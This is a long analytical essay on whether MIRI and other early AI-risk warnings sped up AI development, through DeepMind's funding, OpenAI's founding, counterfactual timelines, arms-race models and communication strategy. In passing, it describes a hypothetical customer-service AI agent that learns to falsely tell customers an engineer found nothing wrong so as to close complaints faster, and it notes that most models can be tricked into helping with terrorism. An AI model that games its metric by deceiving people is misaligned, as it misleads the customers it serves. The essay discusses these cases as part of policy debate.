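Bensinger added that if MIRI did speed things up, it did so even though avoiding any message that might shorten timelines had been one of its top obsessions for more than twenty years. He said this had constrained everything he wrote there and annoyed him. But he has worked at MIRI for 13 years, so he can vouch only for the period since about 2013, which includes the founding of OpenAI but not the Singularity Summits or the recommendation to Thiel. MIRI's own accounts of its publicity in 2013 and 2014 do not mention this worry about timelines.

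He also recalled that MIRI had privately expressed doubts about OpenAI early on, and that people told its staff it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy. If he remembers correctly, MIRI looks less blameworthy for OpenAI, which it is now accused of inspiring, but its doubts don't reduce whatever influence its earlier warnings had.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised both men's posts at length and called this part of Alexander's post "quite unfair". Alexander accepted most of the criticisms and took back a claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, but he did not return to the subject of DeepMind and OpenAI.

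### Which organisation reached whom

In a reply to Alexander, a writer who appears to be Ngo objected that much of the publicity was "not-very-MIRI". Bostrom wrote the bestseller, while Yudkowsky was popularising the danger through Harry Potter fan fiction, which the writer considered aimed much more at "sincere nerds". The writer also doubted that MIRI had planned, or perhaps even endorsed, the Puerto Rico conference.

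Ngo draws the same contrast under his own name in *What just happened?*. He describes *Superintelligence*, which had Bill Gates's endorsement on its cover, as an attempt to make AGI risk a prestigious concern. FLI's conferences then attracted more and more well-known people. Ngo doesn't think Bostrom and FLI were necessarily aiming at Silicon Valley, but its elite were the main people who took the ideas seriously enough to act on them.

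This objection works well for OpenAI but badly for DeepMind. When Hassabis met Thiel in 2010, FLI did not exist and Bostrom had not published his book. The Singularity Institute ran the event where they met, and Yudkowsky supplied the recommendation. OpenAI's founders drew on Bostrom and Hassabis, and MIRI's only traceable contribution was its director's comments on a draft of one of Altman's blog posts. However, Bostrom had learned a good deal from Yudkowsky, so MIRI deserves some indirect credit or blame for the book. Alexander's phrase "directly responsible" fits the funding of DeepMind much better than the founding of OpenAI.

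### What would have come anyway

One argument that the warnings made little difference is that the technology was advancing without them. AlexNet, which set off the boom in 2012, came from a university and ran on graphics chips that manufacturers were already improving for computer games. In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Google had the money, data and chips to continue, and commercial reasons to do so.

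The idea of intelligent machines was familiar too. A commenter on an imaginary history of AI by David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, noted that philosophy teachers covered thinking machines in introductory courses, Deep Blue's chess victory was a major public event, and robot takeovers were standard in science fiction. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were also publishing estimates of when computers would overtake people. The commenter thought that once neural networks improved, engineers would have tried to make them beat humans at Go or hold a better conversation, whether or not anyone had written about superintelligence. Yudkowsky's introductions were a catalyst, but without them other founders would have found other funders, perhaps a little later and with slightly worse results. The commenter's best guess was that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, AI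 in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was.

Manheim replied that people who argue like this treat technology as predetermined. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals and incentives, would have concentrated on large language models if they had led the field. He also pointed out that a workable technology can stall for lack of excitement and investment, as he thought solar and nuclear power had in the 1970s and 1980s.

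The attitudes of leading researchers give his view some support. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, most researchers he met there still thought of the company's AGI mission statement as an eccentricity. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known figures in machine learning, had compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. As late as 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that large language models could not solve problems they had not been trained on. People with these opinions were unlikely to spend a fortune on ever larger language models in the hope of reaching AGI.

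The comparison with solar and nuclear power is weaker because both had to compete with cheap fuel, whereas better image recognition, translation and advertising made money for technology companies almost at once. Neural networks would have kept improving with or without the warnings. Without them, though, laboratories might have waited longer to bet that a much larger language model would be much more capable. OpenAI made that bet early, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. If the warnings substantially changed the timing of advanced AI, they probably did so through OpenAI, which has a weaker connection to MIRI than DeepMind does.

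### A world without the warnings

Manheim wrote an imaginary history, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, in reply to people who blame Yudkowsky or effective altruism for the AI race. He thought they assumed that without the warnings, AI would have come later and people would have worried about safety just as much. In his story, Yudkowsky never speaks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, no prominent computer scientist is worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist.

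In this scenario, AlexNet still appears, but companies take years longer to refit their data centres. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the AI work. By 2021 cloud computing companies are renting out crude language models, which they believe only mimic text and market as routine infrastructure. Models equivalent to GPT-3.5 arrive in 2025 and models as big as GPT-4 in 2026, about three years later than in reality.

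After that the gap closes quickly. Chips have kept improving, so training a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. Chips are also plentiful. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced ones, but in the story it has licensed its technology to several other firms, partly under pressure from European regulators. The big companies go straight on to far larger models in 2027, and by 2028 they have mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

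In the story, a telephone company tells its AI customer service agent to close as many complaints as possible per minute, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. Nobody has prepared for this. The company apologises, and its suppliers respond to such incidents by selling better monitoring, which they call "variance control" because the word "safety" has never caught on. By the time anyone treats safety as urgent, AI agents are involved in decisions throughout logistics and finance.

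Manheim concluded that somebody would eventually have noticed that larger models work better, and that a later discovery would have led to faster progress with far less attention to safety. A commenter on *What just happened?* cited his story to make the same argument, comparing the abilities of large models to treasures available to whoever first buys enough computing power.

Manheim admitted that a story is not evidence, and his ending depends on more than the absence of warnings. One reader said the timeline may need several separate departures from real history. The ASML deal is an obvious one, since it has nothing to do with Yudkowsky. Without it, chips would have been scarcer and catching up would have taken longer.

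The same reader considered another way that world might have noticed the danger. Replika, a company that sells chatbot companions, might have stumbled on large language models and driven some users to suicide, and the government might then have asked what values these machines had. The reader decided this was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's chatbots in the real world. It was also hard to say how many other people could have worked out the danger for themselves, because anyone able to do so had probably already picked up the idea from Yudkowsky.

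The estimates in this dispute look further apart than they are, because each person is imagining the removal of something different:

| Who | What they imagine removing | How much later AI would be |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | MIRI's influence, including anything it did to slow AI down | Not later, or not by much |
| Manheim's commenter | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | Six months to a year, as of 2025 |
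| Alexander | Safety-minded people working at AI companies | "A couple more years" |
| Manheim | The warnings, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | About three years in 2025, hardly any by 2028 |

### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody can measure the effect, but a simple calculation with invented numbers helps to show which judgements matter most. For each laboratory, it multiplies the chance that nothing equivalent would have arisen without the warnings by how many years that laboratory brought advanced AI forward.

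| | Chance of no equivalent | Years brought forward | Expected effect in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, high estimate | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI, high estimate | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| DeepMind, low estimate | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| OpenAI, low estimate | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The high estimates add up to 1.3 years and the low ones to 0.225 years, a little under three months. The high total is nearly six times the low one, but a well-informed person could defend either set of estimates. OpenAI accounts for most of the effect in both.

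This sum treats the two laboratories as unrelated, but Altman and Musk started OpenAI because Google owned DeepMind. Suppose the 0.5 chance of no OpenAI applies only if DeepMind exists. Without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less to fear, so the chance of no OpenAI might be 0.9. The overall chance of no OpenAI is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, and the total rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.62 × 2 = 1.54 years.

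The delays from losing each laboratory may not add up either. With both missing, Google and Meta could have hired many of the same researchers, and they would have had cheaper chips by the time they tried something similar. The delay might then be two years instead of three. The chance that both are missing is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so taking one year off the delay in that case lowers the total by 0.27 years, to 1.27. The corrections cancel out almost exactly here, but with different numbers they could change the answer a great deal.

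These totals cover all the warnings together, and a single organisation's effect must usually be smaller. If MIRI alone had kept quiet, Altman might still have read Bostrom, and Hassabis would still have alarmed Musk. The chance that OpenAI would not exist in a world with DeepMind might then be 0.1 instead of 0.5, and OpenAI's contribution to the high estimate would fall from one year to 0.2. DeepMind's contribution would fall only slightly, because the warnings that reached its founders and investors before 2010 came mostly from MIRI's circle.

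Suppose that either Bostrom's book or Hassabis's conversation with Musk would have been enough to bring about OpenAI. This way of counting then gives each a counterfactual effect of zero, because removing only one would have changed nothing, even though OpenAI would not exist without at least one of them. In *What just happened?* Ngo argues that nobody should take comfort from this. If two groups are trying to do something bad, and it would have happened even if one of them had been absent, he holds both responsible.

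His principle applies less well to people who warn about AI than to people who help to build it, since those giving warnings were not trying to do anything bad. Ngo applies it to Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI. Donors had pledged a billion dollars when OpenAI launched, so the grant looked like a marginal 3 per cent of the total. But only about $133 million in donations arrived, and Open Philanthropy gave more than a fifth of it. Ngo argues more broadly that people who think their contribution is marginal are often wrong when hardly anyone else is acting. The Singularity Institute was also in that position in 2010.

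### Whether earlier AI was worse

Alexander's claim that a couple of extra years would have been worth nothing depends on counting only the time between society starting to take the danger seriously and facing it. Suppose people start taking it seriously in 2023 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, which gives them seven years to prepare. If slower progress had delayed both events by two years, to 2025 and 2032, they would still have had seven years.

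The argument depends on people becoming concerned about AI when they see what it can do, so that slower progress would also delay their concern. ChatGPT seems to support this, since it made far more people think about AI than the Singularity Institute's essays had. But someone in the same discussion who briefs European policymakers on AI reported that only about 2 per cent of those they dealt with had heard enough about the danger to have an opinion. Roughly another 10 per cent had heard something, mostly from people who dismissed it, and the rest had never discussed it. This is one person's impression, but it comes from 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT. If it is roughly right, more powerful AI is not enough to make officials concerned, and somebody has to explain to them what it means.

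Oliver Habryka disagreed with Alexander about the value of a "couple more years". He first took the phrase to mean a short pause in AI development, and replied that MIRI wanted political mechanisms that could stop development for many years and let it resume only when the risks seemed under control. After another participant pointed out the misunderstanding, Habryka said he disagreed just as strongly with what Alexander had meant.

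Habryka argued that much preparation can happen before the public becomes aware of the danger. More than 200 people who feared AI had gone to work at Anthropic or engaged in internal politics at OpenAI. He thought they could have spent those years drafting treaties, encouraging talks between the United States and China, briefing members of Congress and explaining the danger in books and films. He also thought that when nobody knows how to solve a problem, it is best to gain time so that more people can work on it.

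One commenter on *What just happened?* extended this argument to research, saying that some thinking has to happen in sequence, so extra researchers in 2030 cannot make up for years lost earlier. The commenter added that the economic benefits of AI and the advantage of having real systems to study would have come eventually anyway.

By Alexander's measure, it also matters when the acceleration happened. If OpenAI brought forward the arrival of something like ChatGPT, it brought forward the awakening too, and by his reckoning little was lost. But OpenAI also gave Google a serious competitor, and competition since 2022 has probably shortened the period between the awakening and the danger, which is the period Alexander wants to protect. Founding a rival laboratory may therefore have done a lot of harm, even if he is right that an earlier start did none.

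Manheim's story suggests an effect in the opposite direction. If companies begin building large models while chips are still expensive, progress is gradual and people have time to react to each stage. If they begin later, when chips are already cheap, they can go from a clerical tool to something dangerous in a couple of years. If this is right, the warnings may have given people more time to react by prompting companies to start earlier. Whether this outweighs the effect of competition depends largely on how fast chips would have improved without an AI boom to pay for them, and Manheim had to invent that rate for the story.

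### Who would have led instead

Alexander also argued that if MIRI had got its way, less careful people would have built AI. He thought that Anthropic would not exist and no safety-minded people would have joined the laboratories. The race would be between Musk's xAI, Meta and OpenAI, all with LeCun's attitude to safety, and none of them would have a team doing any alignment work beyond stopping its AI from saying offensive things.

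This comparison is about whether worried people should have joined AI companies. It does not show what would have happened without the early warnings, because two of the three companies on his list exist partly because Musk feared AI. Without the warnings, the leaders would more likely have been Google, Microsoft, Meta and some Chinese companies, much as in Manheim's story. Manheim thought founders have a lasting influence on their companies, and saw a "tremendous difference" between the firms that began with safety in mind and those that did not. If he was right, the warnings did some good by reaching Legg and Hassabis, who had at least thought about extinction before they founded DeepMind.

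As evidence that this is worth something in practice, Alexander cited Amodei's appeals to policymakers and the computing power that Anthropic gives to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He also mentioned Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to start a company called Safe Superintelligence and has promised to release nothing until he is sure it is safe. Alexander put Sutskever's resources at $50 billion. But another participant said that, as far as they knew, the company had never published anything about how it planned to make progress on alignment. Habryka thought that one more company trying to build superintelligence was plainly bad.

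A commenter on *What just happened?* made a similar case for Anthropic alone, arguing that it had done more good alignment research than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place and would probably support efforts to pause AI. Ngo replied that this reasoning tends to be circular. A company that trusts its own motives counts its own power as an improvement to the world. When a pause would require giving up some of that power, it decides that the loss would do the world too much harm. He said he would feel significantly better about Anthropic's existence if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

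The warnings also created the field of alignment research, which barely existed in 2010. Ngo credits the people around LessWrong with real discoveries, including the idea that an AI system may acquire goals of its own that differ from the ones its training rewarded. But he now thinks that the field's strategy has produced "little meaningful alignment progress", as he put it in a later discussion, while driving much of the progress in what AI can do. The April reply that appears to be his gives WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, as the clearest example. Many alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, which the reply describes as the precursor to ChatGPT. The second part of *What just happened?* argues that the distinction between research on alignment and research on capabilities has since lost most of its meaning.

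Another commenter on the retrospective asked how Ngo was assessing the counterfactual. Alignment research should be compared with a world in which nobody had publicly attempted it, so pointing to a piece of it that made AI more powerful isn't enough. Companies in that world would still have made AI more powerful, though more slowly, and perhaps nobody would have worked on controlling it.

Wei Dai worries that even successful safety research can do harm. Some faults in an AI system are so obvious that a company will not release it until they are fixed. Fixing them lets the company release the system sooner, along with the faults that nobody has noticed. Another participant answered that companies do not wait even for the obvious problems. Musk's company had released several versions of its chatbot Grok that were more "woke" than he wanted, and users could still trick most current models into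 helping with terrorism. As long as companies release their models without waiting for fixes, good safety research makes AI safer without making it arrive sooner.

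## Whether a more careful public strategy would have worked better

### What people foresaw

Scott Alexander thinks MIRI should have asked in 2010 whether its publicity was likely to backfire. Between 2010 and 2013 several people in or near its circle did ask this or a similar question, but most of them worried about governments and hardly any about investors.

In 2010, the year DeepMind began, the philosopher David Chalmers, who had spoken at the Institute's Singularity Summit, wrote that understanding the Institute's argument could start an arms race. In a footnote to a paper on the Singularity, he described discussing superintelligence with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race "once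 the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". An intelligence explosion is what happens if an AI improves itself faster and faster.

*International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post from late 2013, apparently by Brian Tomasik, quotes the footnote and discusses what to do about it. Its author expected governments to take over any serious AI project, even one at Google, and wanted charities to consider supporting cooperation between states. A friend had objected that governments might start racing sooner if they heard about the race, which would leave less time for safety research. The author consulted people privately and decided that LessWrong was a safe enough place to post, though one reader was amazed that somebody would publish an idea while asking whether to publish it. The post advised reaching a careful consensus before anyone tried to tell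 governments.

Another reader of the post described the general problem: "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power." The reader also pointed out that advising responsible people not to build AI makes it more likely that an irresponsible person will build it first. Altman used much the same reasoning two years later when he proposed OpenAI.

Bostrom had by then named this problem the "attention hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), which classifies the ways true information can do harm. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already public. For example, an enemy looking for a weapon has countless possibilities to search through, and experts who talk mostly about defending against viruses show him where to look. Alexander's complaint is the same, but with an ambitious founder in place of the enemy.

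At a workshop after the 2011 Summit, people in the Institute's circle also listed open questions about strategy, including whether there was "no such thing as bad publicity" when trying to reduce the risk from AI. Luke Muehlhauser repeated that question in 2012 when he introduced a series of posts on strategy, and asked how to avoid an arms race and which research problems were safe to discuss. A sceptical reader asked how he could know that the Institute wasn't increasing the danger by solving problems that would help somebody build AGI earlier.

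In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky published the best-known criticism of the Institute from that time. He argued that an AI designed to be Friendly in the Institute's sense would be extremely dangerous, that the Institute had neglected AI that works as a tool and does not act on its own, and that its predictions relied on too many separate assumptions. These main objections are all about whether the Institute was right, and they leave out the problem of what an ambitious listener might do if he believed the Institute.

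Chalmers foresaw the general danger in 2010, but its particular form was harder to predict, because that meant guessing that a small company with no product would matter more than an army. By the middle of 2014, Google had just bought DeepMind, so the importance of such a company was clear. Bostrom and FLI therefore had more warning than the Institute had in 2010, although their part in founding OpenAI was less direct than the Institute's part in funding DeepMind.

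### A model of a race

The most precise account of the effects of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013, two years before OpenAI began. In it, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be powerful enough to transform the world.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The teams do not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and think a rival's safe victory is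 as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Each extra victory replaces a rival's win, worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the team, with its own, worth *s*, a gain of *es*. But its AI is also less safe by *d* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*ne*), or at complete safety if that number is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore make the winner less careful.

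Now suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up will cut its precautions until winning is no better for it than letting the leader win. This happens at a safety level of (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To stay in front, the leader must lower its own safety level to Δ/*e*. A leader with a small advantage therefore takes few precautions, and the advantage is usually smaller when there are more teams.

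If μ is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| *e* = 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Their result suggests a drawback of publicity that Alexander doesn't mention. Publicity can attract new teams, but existing teams can also learn from it how close their rivals are.

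By this model, founding OpenAI was a mistake, because it added a team and the founders' distrust of Google and Hassabis added enmity. In the model, a rival reacts by taking fewer precautions to stay ahead. When Altman wrote to Musk on launch day about DeepMind's reaction, he was worried instead that it would lure away OpenAI's staff. But the model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Yudkowsky denied this because he thought nobody knew how to do it at any speed. If he was right, even a team with no rivals would be dangerous, and the figures in the table are too low.

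### Five things the organisations could have done instead

Alexander did not say what a more strategic MIRI would have done. The organisations had at least five alternatives, and the table compares each with the ways the warnings may have reached the laboratories. "Open" means the person would probably have acted much as he did.

| Alternative | Legg's wish to build AGI | Thiel's investment | Musk's alarm | Altman's proposal | Main cost |
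|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Open | Closed | Open | Less likely, if Bostrom also kept quiet | Few safety researchers and donors |
| Technical papers only | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Somewhat less likely | Slow recruitment; the public hears only from enthusiasts |
| Private briefings of officials | Open | Closed, if they replaced the Summits | Open | Uncertain | A possible military project |
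| Public warnings without Summits or introductions | Open | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Some income and contacts |
| An early campaign for a ban | Open | Closed | Perhaps diverted | Perhaps diverted | Thiel's donations and researchers' goodwill |

None of the alternatives would have changed Legg's mind about AGI, because he based his forecast on Kurzweil's book. The organisations also had little control over Musk's alarm, which goes back to Hassabis's remark about Mars and the quarrel with Larry Page, both before *Superintelligence* came out.

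Silence would have done the most to keep the Institute away from Thiel. It would also have left public discussion of the subject to Kurzweil and the film industry, and Legg might have gone ahead with fewer worries about safety. Keeping an idea quiet requires everyone who has it to cooperate. If ten people each independently have a one in ten chance of speaking, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues later named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

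The Institute's circle was not good at suppressing ideas, either. In July 2010, a month before Hassabis met Thiel, a LessWrong user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew about it but did not help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and the deletion made it famous. Commenters on *What just happened?* still disagree about who was more at fault. One of them, a research associate at the Institute at the time, thinks few people would remember the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone.

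Publishing only technical papers would have been a milder form of silence, and MIRI came fairly close to it after 2013. There would have been no Summits, so Hassabis could not have used one to approach Thiel. But the people who read technical papers on AI are the ones most able to build it. Legg had come to the subject through this kind of work, the mathematical theory of ideal prediction. The strategy would also have been slow, since most of MIRI's useful recruits came through the Harry Potter story and the Sequences, which are nothing like technical papers.

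Private briefings are harder to judge. The discussion at West Point suggests that officers would have reacted much as founders did, by concluding that somebody else must not build powerful AI first. Landau-Taylor (2025), an early LessWrong organiser, also argues in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that if the US government comes to believe AI is powerful, it will develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a century. He thinks the people who warned about AI had already made the mistake of convincing software entrepreneurs of its power.

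Others thought the government might have been the better audience. One commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay wished that people had doubted his prediction ten years earlier and tried something else. The commenter argued that soldiers are used to thinking about enemies and security, have no culture of moving fast and breaking things, and are less likely than clever programmers to think it would be good for machines to replace people. Another commenter said that safety advocates had mostly kept away from governments until two or three years before because they feared military uses of AI.

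According to the arms race post, government control also has an advantage, because two states can make a treaty and punish each other for breaking it, which dozens of private groups can't easily do. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the part of this argument about the number of teams. But readers pointed out that a treaty on AI would be far harder to check than one on nuclear weapons, since the forbidden project might be a few programmers in a few rooms. Shulman had suggested lie detection as a remedy, but the post's author doubted that governments would tolerate it.

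A campaign for a ban would have been the biggest change, because the Institute hoped to build superintelligence itself and would instead have been opposing its construction. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, recalls that her colleagues were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed persuading people not to build a bad one as hopelessly ambitious. She considered this a double standard and pointed out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, although she knew of no explicit international agreement against it.

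Alexander doubts that such examples apply to AI, because he doesn't think anyone has ever successfully banned something as economically valuable and as far along as AI is now. That objection would have been much weaker in 2005, when AI was worth little and nobody was close to AGI. But with AGI so far off, a ban would have been difficult to write. The Institute was worried about programs that rewrite their own code, so a law based on its ideas might well have missed the neural networks that turned out to matter.

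The campaign would have lost the Institute a good deal of support. Thiel would probably have stopped giving, since he said in 2009 that he was afraid the Singularity would come too late. AI researchers who signed FLI's letter on safety research in 2015 might have refused to meet people who wanted to outlaw their work. But Altman and Musk both asked for regulation in early 2015, before they settled on a laboratory, and Musk funded safety research once FLI had somewhere to send the money. If an organisation had been ready with a draft law and a plan for passing it, he and Altman might have backed that instead. This is a guess, but none of the other alternatives would have given billionaires who were frightened of AI something to do besides starting a laboratory.

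The easiest change would have been to keep writing for the public without running the Summits or recommending AGI companies to investors. The Institute would have missed the income from the Summits at first, but it managed without them after 2012. Most of its useful recruits came from elsewhere, and the public would have lost little, since the Summits' audience was small.

In 2010 the Institute had enough reason to refuse to help DeepMind's founders, even without any insight into the psychology of investors. Hassabis had announced his aim of building AGI in the title of his Summit talk, and the Institute already believed that an AGI built without a solution to the problem of Friendliness could kill everyone. It probably helped them because it still thought that careful people should build AGI first, and they seemed more careful than most. If so, its mistake was in its plan for AI, and paying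 more attention to its publicity would not have corrected it.

### The comparison with Leo Szilard

People who favour silence sometimes cite the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, points out that Szilard turned to urging the United States to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was building one. Henryaj thinks people worried about AI went straight to the second plan, and perhaps should have tried secrecy first.

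Szilard worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. He applied for a patent the next year and later handed it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, he asked the few laboratories working on fission to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi in New York reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in the spring of 1939 his group published measurements that made a chain reaction look likely. Within weeks German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of a chain reaction.

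Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American physicists and journals organised it properly. They used the kind of scheme Grace describes, in which a journal checks a result and records who found it first but keeps back the details. That year Fermi and Szilard withheld the finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

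Szilard was hiding measurements and methods. Henryaj's example of a similar discovery in AI is the scaling laws, which show how predictably a language model improves as it gets bigger. They made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. In 2010 the Institute had nothing like this to hide, only the general idea that machines might surpass people, which was already in films and bestsellers. The general idea of atomic bombs was no secret in the 1930s either. Szilard had read a novel about them by H. G. Wells the year before he thought of the chain reaction. His example is therefore more useful to researchers inside the laboratories than to people giving public warnings.

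The early warnings are more like what Szilard did next. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt extremely powerful bombs might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The United States went on to build the bomb, and Germany never came close. OpenAI began in a similar way, when frightened people decided that a dangerous machine was possible and that the wrong people might get it first. But the letter may have made little difference. The American project moved slowly until 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was practical, and that report might have been enough without the letter.

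### Strategic communication and plain statement

Alexander thinks the Institute's message failed because investors hear about the power of AI and not the danger. This is true of Thiel, but Musk and Altman heard about the danger, described it accurately in public, and started a laboratory partly because of it. The Institute would not have deterred them by saying less about power and more about extinction, and might have made them hurry.

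Alexander's case for strategy is stronger on how to say something than on what to say. He often meets people who tell him that MIRI had put them off AI risk until he explained it differently. He attributes this to MIRI's bad framing and its failure to imagine how its audience would react, not to its honesty. Buck Shlegeris thought Alexander was blaming MIRI too much, at least for Dario Amodei's trouble convincing people, because most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI.

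Rob Bensinger wants experts to state their views even when they sound alarming. He asks whether a company's average statement, with more weight given to the ones it promotes most, would tell an uninformed person how bad the speaker thinks things are. He argues that it is not enough for a careful reader to be able to find a frightening sentence somewhere in the company's publications. His example is Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and that they might do best to practise on more immediate ones. Bensinger thought this was badly misleading because Amodei expected very powerful AI within years. People who trim their message to suit an audience may also misjudge the audience. Bensinger said that his opponents' sense of what people would listen to had failed them "a thousand times over in recent years".

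Oliver Habryka agreed that being too strategic in conversation usually backfires. He understood Bensinger to mean that blurting out what you believe is especially good when you have no reliable idea of how to improve things. MIRI was in that position in the early 2010s. To choose a message by its effects, it would have needed to predict which of its listeners would found a laboratory, and it had no way to do that. But Habryka did not claim that MIRI had always followed this advice, and he thought Yudkowsky had sometimes been too strategic for his taste.

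By 2024, MIRI's official policy was to speak plainly. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay close to respectable opinion and save up credibility for when it was needed. MIRI rejected this advice in its communications strategy for that year: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." It also wanted to address very technical audiences, because only they could hold it to a high standard. If people give their real reasons, strangers can check and correct those reasons and add what they know, an advantage that is lost when speakers choose arguments for their effect.

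Steven Byrnes thinks people in danger should by default be told about it, a view that does not depend on predicting the results. But it allows exceptions, and it does not justify everything the Institute did. The danger was to all of humanity, and very few people came to the Summits. The Institute could have warned people without putting an AGI founder on stage in front of an investor or recommending him afterwards.

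In the April 2026 reply, someone who appears to be Richard Ngo questioned whether hype and strategy are opposites. The writer pointed out that many people who pride themselves on strategy are creating hype now, including those behind *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, so it is odd to blame the earlier hype on a lack of strategy. Being loud gets a person attention and access to power, but it often does little good, because powerful people tend to respond by doing something foolish. The writer therefore grouped hype with careful spin, since both come from thinking about how an audience will react, and contrasted them with honest discourse. In a later discussion of *Situational Awareness*, Ngo described its call for a race as partly a way of getting safety ideas "into the ears of more important people".

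*Racing to the Precipice* is the reply's main example of honest discourse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out their assumptions and showed what followed from them, without telling any particular country or company that it had to win. The example is good but not conclusive, because they assumed that the first AI would be enormously powerful, and a reader who wanted a reason to race could still find one there. The paper may have been harmless largely because so few founders read mathematical papers.

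The Institute's history mostly supports the reply. The Summits were its most calculated publicity, and they did more than anything it published to bring DeepMind and Thiel together. Alexander could answer that a better strategist would have seen the danger, and he may be right. But if every failure is blamed on too little strategy, nothing could show that strategy itself was the problem, and advice to be more strategic doesn't tell anyone what to do differently.

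One commenter on *What just happened?* proposed a simple rule: say true things, don't hide your views, don't speed up AI, and don't found companies that do. Another objected that honest people disagree about whether honesty only forbids lying or also requires giving an accurate impression of everything important, so a person can pick whichever version is convenient. A third replied that communities find it harder to change a settled rule than a prediction, whereas someone who judges everything by its consequences can always find new evidence for joining an AGI company.

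If Yudkowsky had followed the five-year-old's rule in 2010, he could still have published all his essays and warnings, but he would not have recommended DeepMind to Thiel.

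## Whether later warnings had the same effect

If warnings about powerful AI tend to lead people to build it, later warnings should have done so too. Four warnings since 2023 have had large audiences. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*. One of the co-authors, Scott Alexander, accused MIRI a year later of having built up excitement about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

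| Warning | Main audience | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 statement | Governments and the public | That they treat the risk of extinction as a global priority; no particular policy |
| *Situational Awareness* | Silicon Valley and Washington | That the United States guard its AI secrets and stay ahead of China |
| *AI 2027* | Policymakers and general readers | Nothing directly; its authors presented it as a forecast |
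| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The public and governments | A worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence |

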